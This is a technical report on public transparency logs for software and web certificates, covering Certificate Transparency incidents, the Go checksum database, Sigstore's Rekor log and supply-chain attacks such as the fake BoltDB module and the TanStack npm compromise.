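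Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the test over 52 days with six monitors and 8.26 million certificates from about 6,000 domains. They found 14 potential problems in how the monitors were designed or built. Four of the researchers had worked on the earlier study, so this was not an independent check. However, the longer period makes it less likely that a temporary fault explains the results.

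Keeping a complete copy should be easier for a log of software releases than for a certificate log. The main certificate logs were adding more than six million entries a day in 2018, whereas one publisher's releases would fit on an ordinary computer. A monitor that downloads every entry can also calculate the root hash and compare it with the checkpoint. If they match, the monitor has the whole list. Users who only search a monitor's website get no such proof, and none of the services that Li and colleagues tested gave users a way to confirm that the results were complete.

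## Deployed systems: Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency has logged website certificates since 2013, which makes it the longest-running large test of public logging. Browsers stopped trusting one certificate authority after outsiders read the logs. But organisations threatened by false certificates have sometimes taken months to notice them in the logs.

### DigiNotar and the case for logging

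When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to verify that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The website sends a certificate, a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to its domain name. A company or agency called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Browsers and operating systems come with a root store, a list of the authorities they trust. There are hundreds of authorities, and ordinarily any of them can sign a certificate for any domain, so one careless or captured authority endangers every website.

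In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. According to Encryption Consulting (2026), one certificate covered every address ending in google.com. DigiNotar kept quiet about the break-in. The public found out in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome raised the warning because it had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google's sites. Other domain owners had no such protection and no public record of certificates to search.

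A team led by Google designed the logs in response, and the standard, RFC 6962, came out in June 2013. Chrome began to require logging in 2015 for extended-validation certificates, which involve extra checks on the applicant, and in 2018 for most others. Firefox did not enforce logging on desktop computers until February 2025. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) found that Chrome, Edge, Firefox, Safari and Brave all now enforce it. Enforcement therefore reached all the major browsers about twelve years after the standard was published, even though only a handful of companies had to act.

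### From application to alert

A new certificate goes through these steps:

1. The website's owner applies to an authority, which checks that the applicant controls the domain.
2. The authority prepares a precertificate, a draft that browsers will not accept, and submits it to several logs.
3. Each log's operator returns a signed certificate timestamp. This is a signed promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time, usually 24 hours.
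4. The authority puts these promises in the final certificate, signs it and sends it to the owner.
5. The browser checks the signatures of the authority and the log operators. Chrome requires promises from two logs for a certificate that lasts up to 180 days and from three for a longer one. At least two of the logs must have different operators.
6. Monitors read the new entries and alert domain owners, who can ask the authority to revoke any certificate they did not order.

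The authority can issue the certificate without waiting for it to appear in the log, because the log operator only has to promise to add it. Another advantage, according to a Stanford lecture, is that the website's owner does not need to know anything about logs.

### Promises and audits

A dishonest log operator can sign a promise to log a certificate and never add it. The browser would accept the certificate, and monitors would never see it. Checking an inclusion proof would prevent this, though it would not prevent a split view. Treitz found no browser that checks inclusion proofs, partly for privacy reasons, because asking a log operator for a proof would reveal which website the user was visiting.

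Stark and Thompson acknowledged in *Opt-in SCT Auditing* (2020) that Chrome checked the signature on each promise but not whether the operator had kept it, and they proposed checking a sample. In 2021 Chrome began collecting promises from users who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional security feature (DeBlasio, *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, 2021). Chrome's developers have since extended auditing, which Treitz describes as still limited to users who opt in. DeBlasio explained in *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (2023) that Chrome also audits a small share of connections for users with default settings, looking up their promises in a way that hides which of a group of certificates they saw. Chrome does no auditing for users who turn Safe Browsing off.

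Lehmkuhl and Thompson (2024) report in *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* that the code samples one connection in 1,000. Treitz gives the chance that Chrome audits at least one of *n* connections using a false certificate as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the probability that it audits any given connection.

| Connections using the false certificate | Chance of at least one audit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
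| 50 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

Auditing would therefore almost certainly catch an attack on a whole country, but would probably miss one on a single journalist. The chance of catching the attack on the journalist may be even lower than the table shows, because an attacker who can intercept the journalist's connection may also be able to block the audit.

Without an audit, users depend on the log operators. Each browser trusts only seven or eight of them, by Treitz's count. An attacker who has captured an authority can choose which logs to use, so any two dishonest operators are enough to hide a short-lived certificate.

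Google makes the most popular browser, Chrome, and chooses which logs it accepts. Google also operates some of those logs and runs the audits. Until version 100, released in 2022, Chrome also required every certificate to have a promise from a Google log. It dropped that rule partly because auditing had begun. Treitz argues that Google still effectively chooses the logs for other browsers too, because a website sends its certificate before it knows which browser is connecting. A captor who could give orders to Google would weaken several of the checks at once.

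Treitz also used an automated proof tool to compare auditing with gossip. Clients that shared checkpoints with a monitor could expose a log operator's split view. But without the certificate, the monitor could not determine whether it was false or which authority had signed it. An audit that includes the certificate can identify the dishonest operator and the dishonest authority.

### Symantec loses the browsers' trust

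In September 2015 Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate it had not ordered. Thawte, an authority owned by the security company Symantec, had prepared the certificate and had to log it under Chrome's early rule for extended-validation certificates.

Symantec said its staff had been running tests, and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found more after searching the logs for a few minutes. Symantec looked again and reported another 164 certificates covering 76 domains, as well as 2,458 certificates for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

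In January 2017 Ayer, the founder of SSLMate, pointed out more suspicious Symantec certificates. Google's engineers eventually questioned at least 30,000, though Symantec maintained that it had wrongly issued only 127. Chrome stopped accepting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert.

Treitz cites Symantec as a success for Certificate Transparency, and the case is good evidence that exposure can seriously harm the offender. But the faults were mostly carelessness, and nobody showed that an attacker had used the certificates. The penalty also depended on browser makers, who could end Symantec's access to their users without its consent.

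The logs make such penalties easier to enforce. When Chrome phases out an authority, it can reject only certificates whose log promises are dated after a cutoff, so it still accepts the certificates that websites already have. The authority cannot get around this by backdating new certificates, because the log operators supply the dates.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Millions of devices use Cloudflare's service at the network address 1.1.1.1 to translate website names into network locations. Devices that connect securely check a certificate for 1.1.1.1, so an attacker who had a false certificate and could intercept the traffic might read their requests or send them to the wrong websites.

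Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina called them internal tests and said it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare could not confirm this, but found no evidence of misuse. Fina revoked five of the certificates within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for periods ranging from about nine days to more than three months.

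All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare runs a log and a monitor that warns customers about this kind of certificate, yet it did not respond until 3 September 2025, 563 days after Fina issued the first one. An outsider had posted about the certificates on the forum Hacker News on 1 September, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports over the next two days. A message to a public mailing list then reached the right team, which declared an incident about an hour later. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina revoked the last three the next morning.

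Cloudflare gave three reasons for missing them:

- Its monitoring system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses.
- Even if it had, Cloudflare had not set up good enough filters, and it had too many names and certificates to review by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, Cloudflare had not turned them on for all its domains.

Cloudflare also called the detection lucky. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged, so the certificates could have worked in them without appearing in a log. Microsoft trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android did not, so an attack would have threatened mainly software that relied on Microsoft's list of trusted authorities and did not enforce logging.

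After the 1.1.1.1 certificates became known, participants in the discussion that followed Zhang (2025), *Incident Report*, looked through Fina's other entries and found more problems within about a day. One certificate, apparently false, was for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Other certificates covered private network addresses or had spaces in their domain names. The discovery of one bad entry could therefore lead people to a captor's other bad entries.

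### The jabber.ru interception

In October 2023 an administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service with servers in Germany, got a warning that its certificate had expired, although the certificate on the server was still valid. The expired certificate was a false one used by someone who had been intercepting users' connections in the networks of the service's two hosting companies, Hetzner and Linode.

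The interceptor had been getting certificates for the service since April from Let's Encrypt, a free, non-profit certificate authority. Let's Encrypt checks automatically that an applicant controls the domain, but the interceptor controlled the server's internet connection and could pass the check. Let's Encrypt logged the certificates as usual, so anyone could have seen them for about six months, but the administrators were not monitoring the logs. They suspected that German authorities had ordered the hosting companies to cooperate, but nobody has confirmed this.

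The administrators could have found the interception months earlier by comparing the logs with their own records. Once they were suspicious, the logs helped them work out when it had begun.

### Cheaper logs

The original logs became very expensive to run as certificates multiplied. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) reports that by 2025 Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in total in 2013. It spent nearly seven figures a year on cloud services for its logs. Each log was split into parts of 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log had failed when its database reached a 16-tebibyte limit. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload a log, but limiting their speed delayed the discovery of bad certificates. Several important logs also failed to add certificates within the time their operators had promised.

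Static logs, which Filippo Valsorda designed with help from Let's Encrypt and others, avoid much of this by publishing their entries as cacheable tiles. McPherrin reports in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* that Valsorda's own log runs on a single server and costs about $10,000 a year. An honest operator of a static log adds each certificate before signing the promise to include it, but a dishonest one can still sign without adding anything.

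Lower costs could attract more operators. Ristić (2025), in *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, notes that Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates. New operators reduce dependence on those five, but if browsers accept promises from any two operators, they also give an attacker more candidates to corrupt.

Monitors that had not updated their software for the new format would miss every certificate that appeared only in static logs. So when Chrome began accepting static logs in March 2025, it also required at least one promise from an older log. After many major monitors had added support for static logs, DeBlasio (2025) proposed in *Discussion* that Chrome drop this requirement, and Chrome's current policy no longer includes it. Let's Encrypt stopped adding certificates to its older logs in November 2025 and scheduled their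 closure for 28 February 2026. It now runs only static logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*.

*Static Certificate Transparency*, by the certificate search service MerkleMap, objects that static logs cannot look up a proof from a certificate's hash alone. It also complains that Google promoted the format through Chrome's market power instead of a standards body.

### Chrome's rules in 2026

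Before 2026 an authority could issue an unlogged certificate without breaking Chrome's rules. Chrome would reject the certificate, but other programs might accept it. Chrome (2026) has closed part of this gap. Since 15 June 2026, authorities in its root store must log every precertificate before they issue the corresponding certificate. Chrome recommends but does not require that they also log the final certificate within 24 hours, although DigiCert (2026) told its customers that Google required both.

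The new rule can help programs that do not check for logging themselves, as long as they trust only authorities that follow it. It would not have bound Fina, which was not in Chrome's root store. It also works only if the authority obeys it, and an intruder like the one at DigiNotar would ignore it. Only a client that rejects unlogged certificates can stop such an attacker from secretly using one.

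Enforcement can also cause outages. Ristić points out that authorities cannot issue usable certificates if too few logs are working. According to Ayer's blog, agwa.name, some new certificates failed on Apple devices in 2026 because Apple did not yet accept the DigiCert logs they relied on.

Chrome stops requiring promises when its list of approved logs is more than 70 days old, because an old copy might otherwise reject good certificates from logs it does not recognise. An attacker who could block a user's updates for ten weeks could exploit this. A software updater that enforces logging faces a similar choice. If it stops enforcing logging when its list gets too old, an attacker can wait until that happens, but if it refuses to install anything, its user may be stuck without security fixes.

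### Merkle tree certificates

Browser makers are now planning certificates that include an inclusion proof instead of separate log promises. The immediate reason is that the post-quantum signatures needed to resist quantum computers are much larger than current ones, and an ordinary web connection needs several. The plans have become more urgent since the December 2026 warnings about current cryptography, because an attacker who could forge witnesses' signatures might also be able to forge those of authorities and log operators.

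To issue a Merkle tree certificate, an authority adds it to a tree and periodically signs the root, so one signature can cover millions of certificates. Each website sends a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. If the browser already has recent information about the tree, the connection needs only one signature, one public key and one inclusion proof, according to InfoQ (2025).

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) argues that an authority cannot issue such a certificate without including it in a public tree. The browser's check guarantees that the certificate is in some tree, but the authority runs the log itself and could create a split view. The design therefore also uses cosigners, outside parties similar to witnesses. According to Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026), Apple will require three cosignatures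 and limit certificates to seven days.

TechSpot reports that Chrome and Cloudflare have tested the design with about 1,000 certificates on live connections. Each one had an ordinary certificate as a backup. transparency.dev notes that the experiment did not include outside witnesses or copies of the log, so it provides more evidence about speed and reliability than about protection from a dishonest authority.

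Google plans to start with existing log operators in early 2027 and open the system to more authorities in the third quarter. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue the certificates by the end of March, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). Let's Encrypt (2026) has more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency to develop its own system by the end of 2027.

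### What carries over to software

A software publisher could use much of the same technology. Static logs are cheap enough for a small organisation to run. Software also doesn't need promises of later inclusion, because an update can usually wait until it is logged, then ship with its inclusion proof.

The separation between the parties is harder to copy for software releases. A certificate authority that issues a false certificate needs a browser to accept it, and another company usually makes that browser. The domain's real owner can also recognise the certificate as false in the log. Most software publishers write their own updaters and are the only ones who know which releases should exist.

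| | Web certificates | Most release channels |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse an unlogged item | The browser | The publisher's own updater |
| Who knows which entries are false | The domain owner | The publisher |
| What an entry shows | A readable domain name | Often only a hash |
| Who can penalise the signer | Browser makers | Sometimes an app store or operating-system maker |

Once a publisher is captured, nobody fills the domain owner's role. An app store or operating-system maker could still refuse unlogged releases, as a browser refuses unlogged certificates, but it would need outsiders to tell it which logged releases were malicious.

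Those outsiders would have a harder job than Cloudflare or the administrators of jabber.ru, who only had to compare the logs with lists of certificates they had ordered. Both had good reason to look but missed false certificates for months.

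## Deployed systems: the Go checksum database

When a developer adds a public library to a program written in Go, a programming language developed at Google, the go command looks up the library's hash in a public log called the Go checksum database and rejects the download if its hash does not match. According to the Go team's page for the service, this has been the default since version 1.13.

Go libraries come in modules with numbered versions. The modules are stored on many code hosts, such as GitHub, and their authors do not have to sign them. Cox and Valsorda's *Proposal* (2019), which set out the design, therefore treats a download as correct if it is the same code that everyone else gets for that version. Authors have no signing keys to lose, but the check doesn't show who published the code.

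### Following one download

Suppose a developer adds version 1.5.2 of rsc.io/quote, the proposal's example. The go command normally downloads it from Google's module mirror, which keeps copies of public modules, and then checks it:

1. The client looks in go.sum, a file in the developer's project that lists the hashes of modules the project already uses. If this version is there, the client compares the hashes and needs no lookup.
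2. If it is not there, the client asks the database for the module and version. The server returns the log entry, its position and a signed checkpoint. If nobody has requested this version before, the server first fetches the module and logs its hash.
3. The client verifies the checkpoint's signature with a public key built into the go command. It then checks that the new checkpoint and the last one it saved belong to the same log, and saves whichever is newer.
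4. The client checks that the entry is in the log.
5. The client compares the logged hash with the hash of the downloaded module. If they match, it adds the hash to go.sum and the build continues.

If the two checkpoints conflict, Go's client stops with a "SECURITY ERROR". It prints both checkpoints and a proof of the conflict, so the developer has evidence even if the server later disappears. The client also stops if the module's hash is wrong or the database does not respond. If it continued without a response, as Cox and Valsorda point out, an attacker could get any module accepted by blocking the connection to the database.

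A Go client without a saved checkpoint accepts the first validly signed one it receives. Clearing the module cache doesn't delete the checkpoint, but a build server that starts every job with a clean disk never has one saved, so it can't detect that today's log is inconsistent with yesterday's. An attacker who controlled the log would not have to keep a false log consistent from one job to the next. The project's go.sum file would still protect any module versions it already listed.

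Users can turn the check off for all modules by setting GOSUMDB to "off", or for modules whose names match a list by setting GONOSUMDB. GOPRIVATE also exempts the modules it lists, and makes the client fetch them directly instead of through the mirror. Companies need these exemptions because a lookup would reveal the names of their private modules to the database. Fetching public modules directly from a code host does not turn the check off.

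The rules are stricter for Go's own toolchain (the compiler and related tools). Go's download code requires a lookup for toolchains, so the download fails if the user has turned the check off. The only exceptions are for testing a toolchain from a local folder and for the mirror's own first download.

### The first hash stays

The database keeps the first hash it records for each module version and gives that hash to every later client. If a code host sends one developer different code under the same version number, the hash will not match. For the same reason, the module's author cannot change a version after someone has used it.

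| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| A code host sends one developer altered code for an existing version | The client rejects it |
| An author changes the code of an existing version | The client rejects the new code |
| The mirror alters a module that the log already lists | The client rejects it |
| A captor publishes a malicious new version | Every client that requests it accepts it |
| A captor creates a version number that only the victim will request | The client accepts it, but the entry is public |
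| The log's operator shows the victim a false log | The client accepts it |

The fifth row is the "hidden version" attack that Hof and Carle described for Debian. It is riskier for the captor here than in a log that lists only hashes, because the entry includes the module's name and version. An author who searches the log can recognise a version they did not release, or compare a logged hash with their own code, but this doesn't help if the author is the captor.

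The Merkle tree does not enforce the first-seen rule. Google's server could add a second hash for the same version without breaking any consistency proof, so somebody has to look for duplicates. Source Spotter, an independent auditor run by SSLMate founder Andrew Ayer, has done this since 2020.

### The false BoltDB

An attacker used the permanence of Go's records to hide a malicious copy of BoltDB, a database module. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reports that 8,367 other packages depended on the real module, github.com/boltdb/bolt. The copy, github.com/boltdb-go/bolt, contained a backdoor that let the attacker control infected machines remotely.

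After the mirror had stored the malicious version, the attacker changed the repository's version tag to point to harmless code. Anyone who then read the code on GitHub saw nothing wrong, while the go command kept installing the backdoored version. TechRadar's *A cracked malicious version of a Go package lay undetected online* reported that the attack began in 2021 and went unnoticed for about three years. Boychenko's employer, the security company Socket, made the attack public on 4 February 2025. The next day, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed every version of the copy as malicious.

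Socket described this as an attack on the mirror's caching. Valsorda, in *Inspecting the Source of Go Modules*, says the weakness is in GitHub's web pages, which show whatever code a tag currently points to without comparing it with the log. His explanation is more convincing. If Go had followed the changed tag, new users would have received the clean code, but the attacker could have switched the tag back to the malicious code whenever a suitable victim appeared. The mirror's copy also preserved the evidence the attacker had tried to hide.

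The attack still weakens the case that a public record would deter a captor. The log entry was public throughout and followed the log's rules, since it gave one hash for one version of a new module. The attacker impersonated BoltDB without capturing it, but someone who had captured a real module could also publish a malicious version, wait for the mirror to store it, and then put clean code on GitHub for reviewers to read.

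### Reading the code that clients receive

Valsorda's remedy is to get the source through Go's own tools. The "go mod download" command fetches a module, checks it as usual and can report the module's folder, so a reviewer can read the files there. He also supplies an instruction for AI coding agents to read dependencies this way.

Reading code in a browser is more convenient, but pkg.go.dev, Go's documentation site, still links to pages on code hosts. Cox made a simple viewer that shows the module's actual source, and Valsorda made another at pkg.geomys.dev. Valsorda's viewer takes files from the mirror's copy of the module, so it would have shown the backdoor in the fake BoltDB. It does not yet check them against the log, which would require downloading the whole module because the logged hash covers all of it. It relies on Google's mirror to send the right files, so the go command is safer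 for someone worried that Google itself might be captured.

Valsorda also described a planned command, "go mod verify -tag", that would compare a local copy of a repository with the log, so that authors could confirm the database had recorded the code they meant to publish. The Go 1.27 release notes, from August 2026, do not list it.

### Rebuilding Go itself

Since version 1.21, the go command has automatically downloaded a newer toolchain when a module needs one. It then runs that toolchain without the developer choosing to install it, so Google, or anyone who has captured its release channel, could run code directly on developers' machines. A malicious compiler could also put a backdoor in everything they build.

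The Go checksum database records the hash of each toolchain, and outsiders can rebuild the toolchain from source to check it. *Perfectly Reproducible, Verified Go Toolchains* (Cox, 2023) explains that Go 1.21 was the first toolchain whose build output depended only on its source code. Outsiders can rebuild it with a different operating system, processor or earlier Go compiler and still get the same bytes.

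Go's developers removed the usual causes of mismatches between builds, such as dates and folder names, and stopped using the local machine's C compiler, which could produce different output on different systems. Google builds each release on both Linux and Windows machines and publishes it only if the results match.

Google also publishes a program that rebuilds the releases, and runs it every night. It checks the macOS and Windows installers less directly, by comparing the files inside them with a rebuilt toolchain. These installers matter because someone installing Go for the first time does not yet have a client that can check the log.

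Google's nightly checks don't help much if Google itself has captured the release channel. *I'm Independently Verifying Go's Reproducible Builds* (Ayer, 2025) describes how Source Spotter was extended to also rebuild toolchains. When a new toolchain appears in the log, Source Spotter downloads the source, builds it on a rented Amazon server and compares the hashes. By 29 October 2025 it had reproduced all 2,672 toolchains released since Go 1.21.0, for every operating system and processor type.

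Go's compiler is written in Go, so Ayer needed an earlier compiler he could trust. He began with Go 1.4.3, which a C compiler can build. He used it to build Go 1.17.13, which he then used to build Go 1.20.14. He repeated the process on two Linux distributions, Debian and Amazon Linux, with two C compilers, GCC and Clang, and got the same bytes every time. Source Spotter used Go 1.20.14 to rebuild Go 1.21 to 1.23. It rebuilds later versions with toolchains it has already verified.

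Ayer considers a compiler backdoor "vanishingly unlikely" after this test. The test is strong evidence, but it does not completely rule out a malicious utility present in both distributions, like the one in Malka and colleagues' attack on NixOS.

The macOS toolchains contain signatures that only Google can make, so Source Spotter uses code that Google wrote to remove the signatures before comparing the files. Ayer at first admitted that he did not understand this code and could not tell whether it might also remove a backdoor. He later learned enough about the file format to be confident in the code.

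A more serious gap was that Ayer was building from source archives that the log does not list, so Google could have sent Source Spotter, and nobody else, source containing a backdoor. The rebuild would then have matched a malicious toolchain while everyone else read clean code. Ayer publishes the hash of each archive so that others can compare it with theirs. Cox suggested building from the source included in the toolchain files, whose hashes are in the log. Valsorda suggested using Go's public Git repository, because many developers already have copies to compare, and Ayer favoured this idea.

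### What still depends on Google

Google runs the mirror and the log, and releases the toolchain, which includes the client that checks the log. Cox and Valsorda considered having three or five organisations vouch for each module, with clients requiring a majority to agree. They rejected this because it would cost more and would not reveal an attack by anyone who controlled the majority. They thought a single log would make a targeted attack hard enough to hide, especially if users reached it through mirrors belonging to different organisations.

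A developer can still arrange this by choosing another organisation's mirror, which can also relay the log. A captor would then have to control both Google's log and that mirror to show the developer a false version. By default, though, the client uses Google's mirror as well as its log.

Flaws in the client have also weakened the check. Earlier in 2026, Go's developers fixed one that let a malicious mirror serve altered modules and toolchains undetected. According to Go's report on the flaw (2026), the client accepted a module when the database's reply contained no hash for it. Developers who chose an outside mirror to reduce their dependence on Google were therefore exposed to tampering by that mirror.

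In August, Go's security team (2026) announced fixes for two more flaws. One, found by Valsorda, again let a malicious mirror bypass the check. The other let a mirror and a database working together deliver code that was not in the log. Google runs the default mirror and database, so a captor who controlled both could have used this second flaw to send a targeted update without leaving a public entry. The team did not report any attacks, but told users how to look up all their modules again in case they had received altered ones.

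Cox and Valsorda hoped in 2019 that organisations with their own mirrors would routinely audit the log. By late 2026, Source Spotter appeared to be the only independent auditor that published its results, though some companies may run audits privately. Others have written auditing tools, such as *sdbv*, which checks that a newer log contains an older one. A copy of Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor* page from 15 February 2026 shows that it had verified all 50,138,204 entries then in the log. If Ayer stopped running Source Spotter, there might be no public check independent of Google.

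As of July 2026, the standard client's code does not require witness signatures either, and accepts a checkpoint signed only by the log. Neither the 1.27 release notes nor the November fixes in Releasebot's *Go Updates & Release Notes* (2026) mention any change to this. OmniWitness has covered Go's log, but an attacker does not need its witnesses' signatures to get a false checkpoint past the client.

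A captor who controlled Google's services could therefore show one developer a false log that listed a malicious toolchain. Source Spotter would rebuild the normal toolchain from the public log and find nothing wrong. The developer could expose the false log by using one command to send their saved checkpoint to Source Spotter. The go command does not do this automatically, and the malicious toolchain could run and replace the checkpoint with a genuine one before the developer sent it.

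## Deployed systems: Sigstore's Rekor log and package registries

Go's log records the contents of each library version but not who published it. Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly by open-source projects, keeps a public log called Rekor that also records which identity signed each file. npm supports Sigstore, and the Sigstore project says that Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central (the main registry for Java) adopted it between May 2024 and January 2025. NVIDIA began using it for AI models in July 2025.

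### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher normally has to keep a signing key secret for years. With Sigstore, each key can last for a single signature. Suppose a project builds its releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs:

1. GitHub gives the build job a signed token. The token names the project's repository and the workflow, which is the script the job is running.
2. The job makes a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
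3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that repository and workflow. The certificate expires within minutes.
4. The job signs the artifact, or a provenance attestation that contains the artifact's hash, and discards the secret key.
5. The job submits the signature to Rekor, which logs it and returns an inclusion proof.
6. The publisher distributes the signature, certificate and proof with the artifact.

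An attacker who breaks into the publisher's computers a week later will find no signing key to steal. One who steals a token can still sign, but should be able to only briefly. That limit has failed at least once. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a Sigstore flaw, involving unusual Ed25519 keys, that turned one stolen token into permanent signing access.

### What a verifier has to know

The verifier, often the command-line tool Cosign, checks that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature matches the file, that the log contains the entry, and that the signature was made during the certificate's short validity period. The last check is necessary because the certificate has nearly always expired by the time a user verifies the file.

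Anyone with a GitHub account can pass these four checks by signing a malicious file under their own name. The verifier therefore has to specify the expected identity and the service that should have authenticated it. The sample command in Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* includes both. If the check passes, the user knows that a job running under the project's identity signed this exact file at about this time.

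Few people go to this trouble. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) points out that users would have to know the right signer, build service and repository for every project whose images they download. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on groups of servers, has turned instead to signed summaries, in which a trusted party checks all the evidence for an image and signs one statement of the result. This is much easier for users, but anyone who captures that party can approve a bad image.

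The verifier's software can also have bugs. In January 2026, OSV's *GO-2026-4309* (2026) listed a flaw that made Cosign accept any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions. An attacker might have been able to present the entry for an unrelated file and keep the malicious release out of the log.

### What the registries sign

A registry's own signature proves much less than a provenance attestation. Registries such as npm and PyPI do not build the packages themselves, so the signature shows only that a file has not changed since the upload (Nesbitt 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). This protects users from a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen password or token is signed just like a genuine one.

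Provenance in the usual format identifies the source repository, the exact source version and the workflow that built the package. PyPI's publish attestation records only which approved publisher uploaded the file.

Several registries also offer trusted publishing, in which a project's workflow uploads releases using its own identity token. The project no longer needs a long-lived upload token that somebody could steal. But anyone who takes over the workflow can publish a malicious release, and it will come with a valid attestation.

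### Rekor v2

Sigstore made a redesigned log, Rekor v2, generally available on 10 October 2025. Like the newer certificate logs, it publishes its entries as tiles, which are cheap to store and serve. Sigstore also periodically starts a new log at a new web address and freezes the previous one, so that no log grows forever.

Version 1 of Rekor supplied its own signed timestamp with each entry. Version 2 leaves this to a separate timestamp authority, so a captured log cannot backdate a signature on its own. Publishers can choose an outside authority, but many will probably use the public one that Sigstore also runs. Anyone who captured Sigstore would then control both the log and the timestamp authority.

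Witnessing is the change in Rekor v2 that matters most for split views. Rekor v2 takes a few seconds to answer because it processes entries in batches, and this delay gives witnesses time to sign. Sigstore's *Rekor v2*, which announced the test version in April 2025, listed witnessing as not yet implemented, and the October announcement said it was coming soon. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes witnessing as part of v2, but neither Sigstore's clients nor Go's appear to require witness signatures yet.

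Most signatures still go to the old log, v1. Sigstore had intended to make v2 the default but announced in 2026 that its public service would stay with v1 "for the foreseeable future". Clients need changes to work with v2 and will need more for post-quantum signatures, so Sigstore wants to avoid disrupting users twice. Its main client libraries, including those for Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, can already handle v2 entries, but projects have to opt in to sign to the new log.

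The post-quantum design may change the system more than v2 did. Transparency.dev's conference talk *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a plan to rebuild Sigstore's signing and verification around the log, partly because post-quantum keys and signatures are much larger.

### Alerts for maintainers

The rekor-monitor program checks that nobody has altered old log entries and searches new ones for an identity that the user specifies. In *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log*, the security company Trail of Bits describes its work to make the program ready for everyday use. If a Python project publishes from its GitHub repository, its maintainers can run the monitor as a scheduled GitHub job and get a notice whenever that repository's identity appears in the log. Trail of Bits suggested a hosted service with email-style subscriptions as a next step, since many maintainers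 will not set up their own monitor.

The monitor's notice comes too late to stop the release. Rekor accepts any properly signed entry, and the attacker can upload the package as soon as the entry exists. The monitor finds the entry on its next run, and then a maintainer has to read the notice, decide that the release is not theirs and get the registry to remove it. Only a client-side waiting period would give the maintainer time to do this before anyone installed the package.

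Searching Rekor v1 may also be impractical. NVIDIA wanted to watch for misuse of the identity that signs releases of AICR, one of its software projects. Rekor v1 cannot search by that kind of identity, so the monitor had to read every entry, and NVIDIA found that it read them about 50 times slower than the log was growing. Rekor v2 delivers 256 entries at a time, which made scanning roughly 100 times faster, enough for one worker to keep up. AICR now signs to v2 for this reason.

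Moving AICR's signatures to v2 may not be enough, however. NVIDIA's verification tool accepts entries from both logs because older releases remain in v1. Someone who stole AICR's identity could apparently sign a malicious release and record it in v1, where NVIDIA cannot keep up with new entries, and users' checks would still pass. To prevent this, the tool would have to refuse v1 entries dated after the switch.

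### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of each of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. The packages stole passwords and access keys from the machines that installed them, and used these to publish infected versions of other people's packages. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath, and reached two OpenAI employees' devices.

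TanStack's *Postmortem* explains that a proposed code change from an outsider left malicious files where the project's release process would later load them. When maintainers approved two unrelated changes, the release process started and ran the attacker's code, which took the job's identity token and used it to publish to npm. The attacker did not steal an npm password or upload token, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) confirms that the attacker never modified the release workflow.

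The attestations were therefore valid, and correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and main branch. A user who had specified exactly that identity would have accepted all 84 versions. One workflow could publish every package tied to its repository, which is how the attack compromised so many at once. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that developers discussing the attack called trusted publishing a double-edged sword for this reason.

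An outside researcher reported the attack with a detailed analysis. TanStack says this took about 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report at around 19:50 UTC, 29 minutes after the first batch and 24 after the second. The postmortem's summary credits the report to Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity, while its timeline credits a researcher called carlini. In *TanStack npm Packages Compromised*, published the same day, Kurmi (2026) wrote that StepSecurity's feed of package releases had flagged the new versions. Neither TanStack nor Kurmi credits Rekor with raising the alarm.

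TanStack's postmortem lists the lack of an alarm on its own releases among its failings. An alert based on Rekor could probably have helped. The maintainers had just approved two changes, so a few notices might have looked routine, but 84 would not have. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the last good release of most affected packages was in March. But even an instant alert would have beaten the researcher by less than half an hour, and an hourly monitor might have been slower than the researcher.

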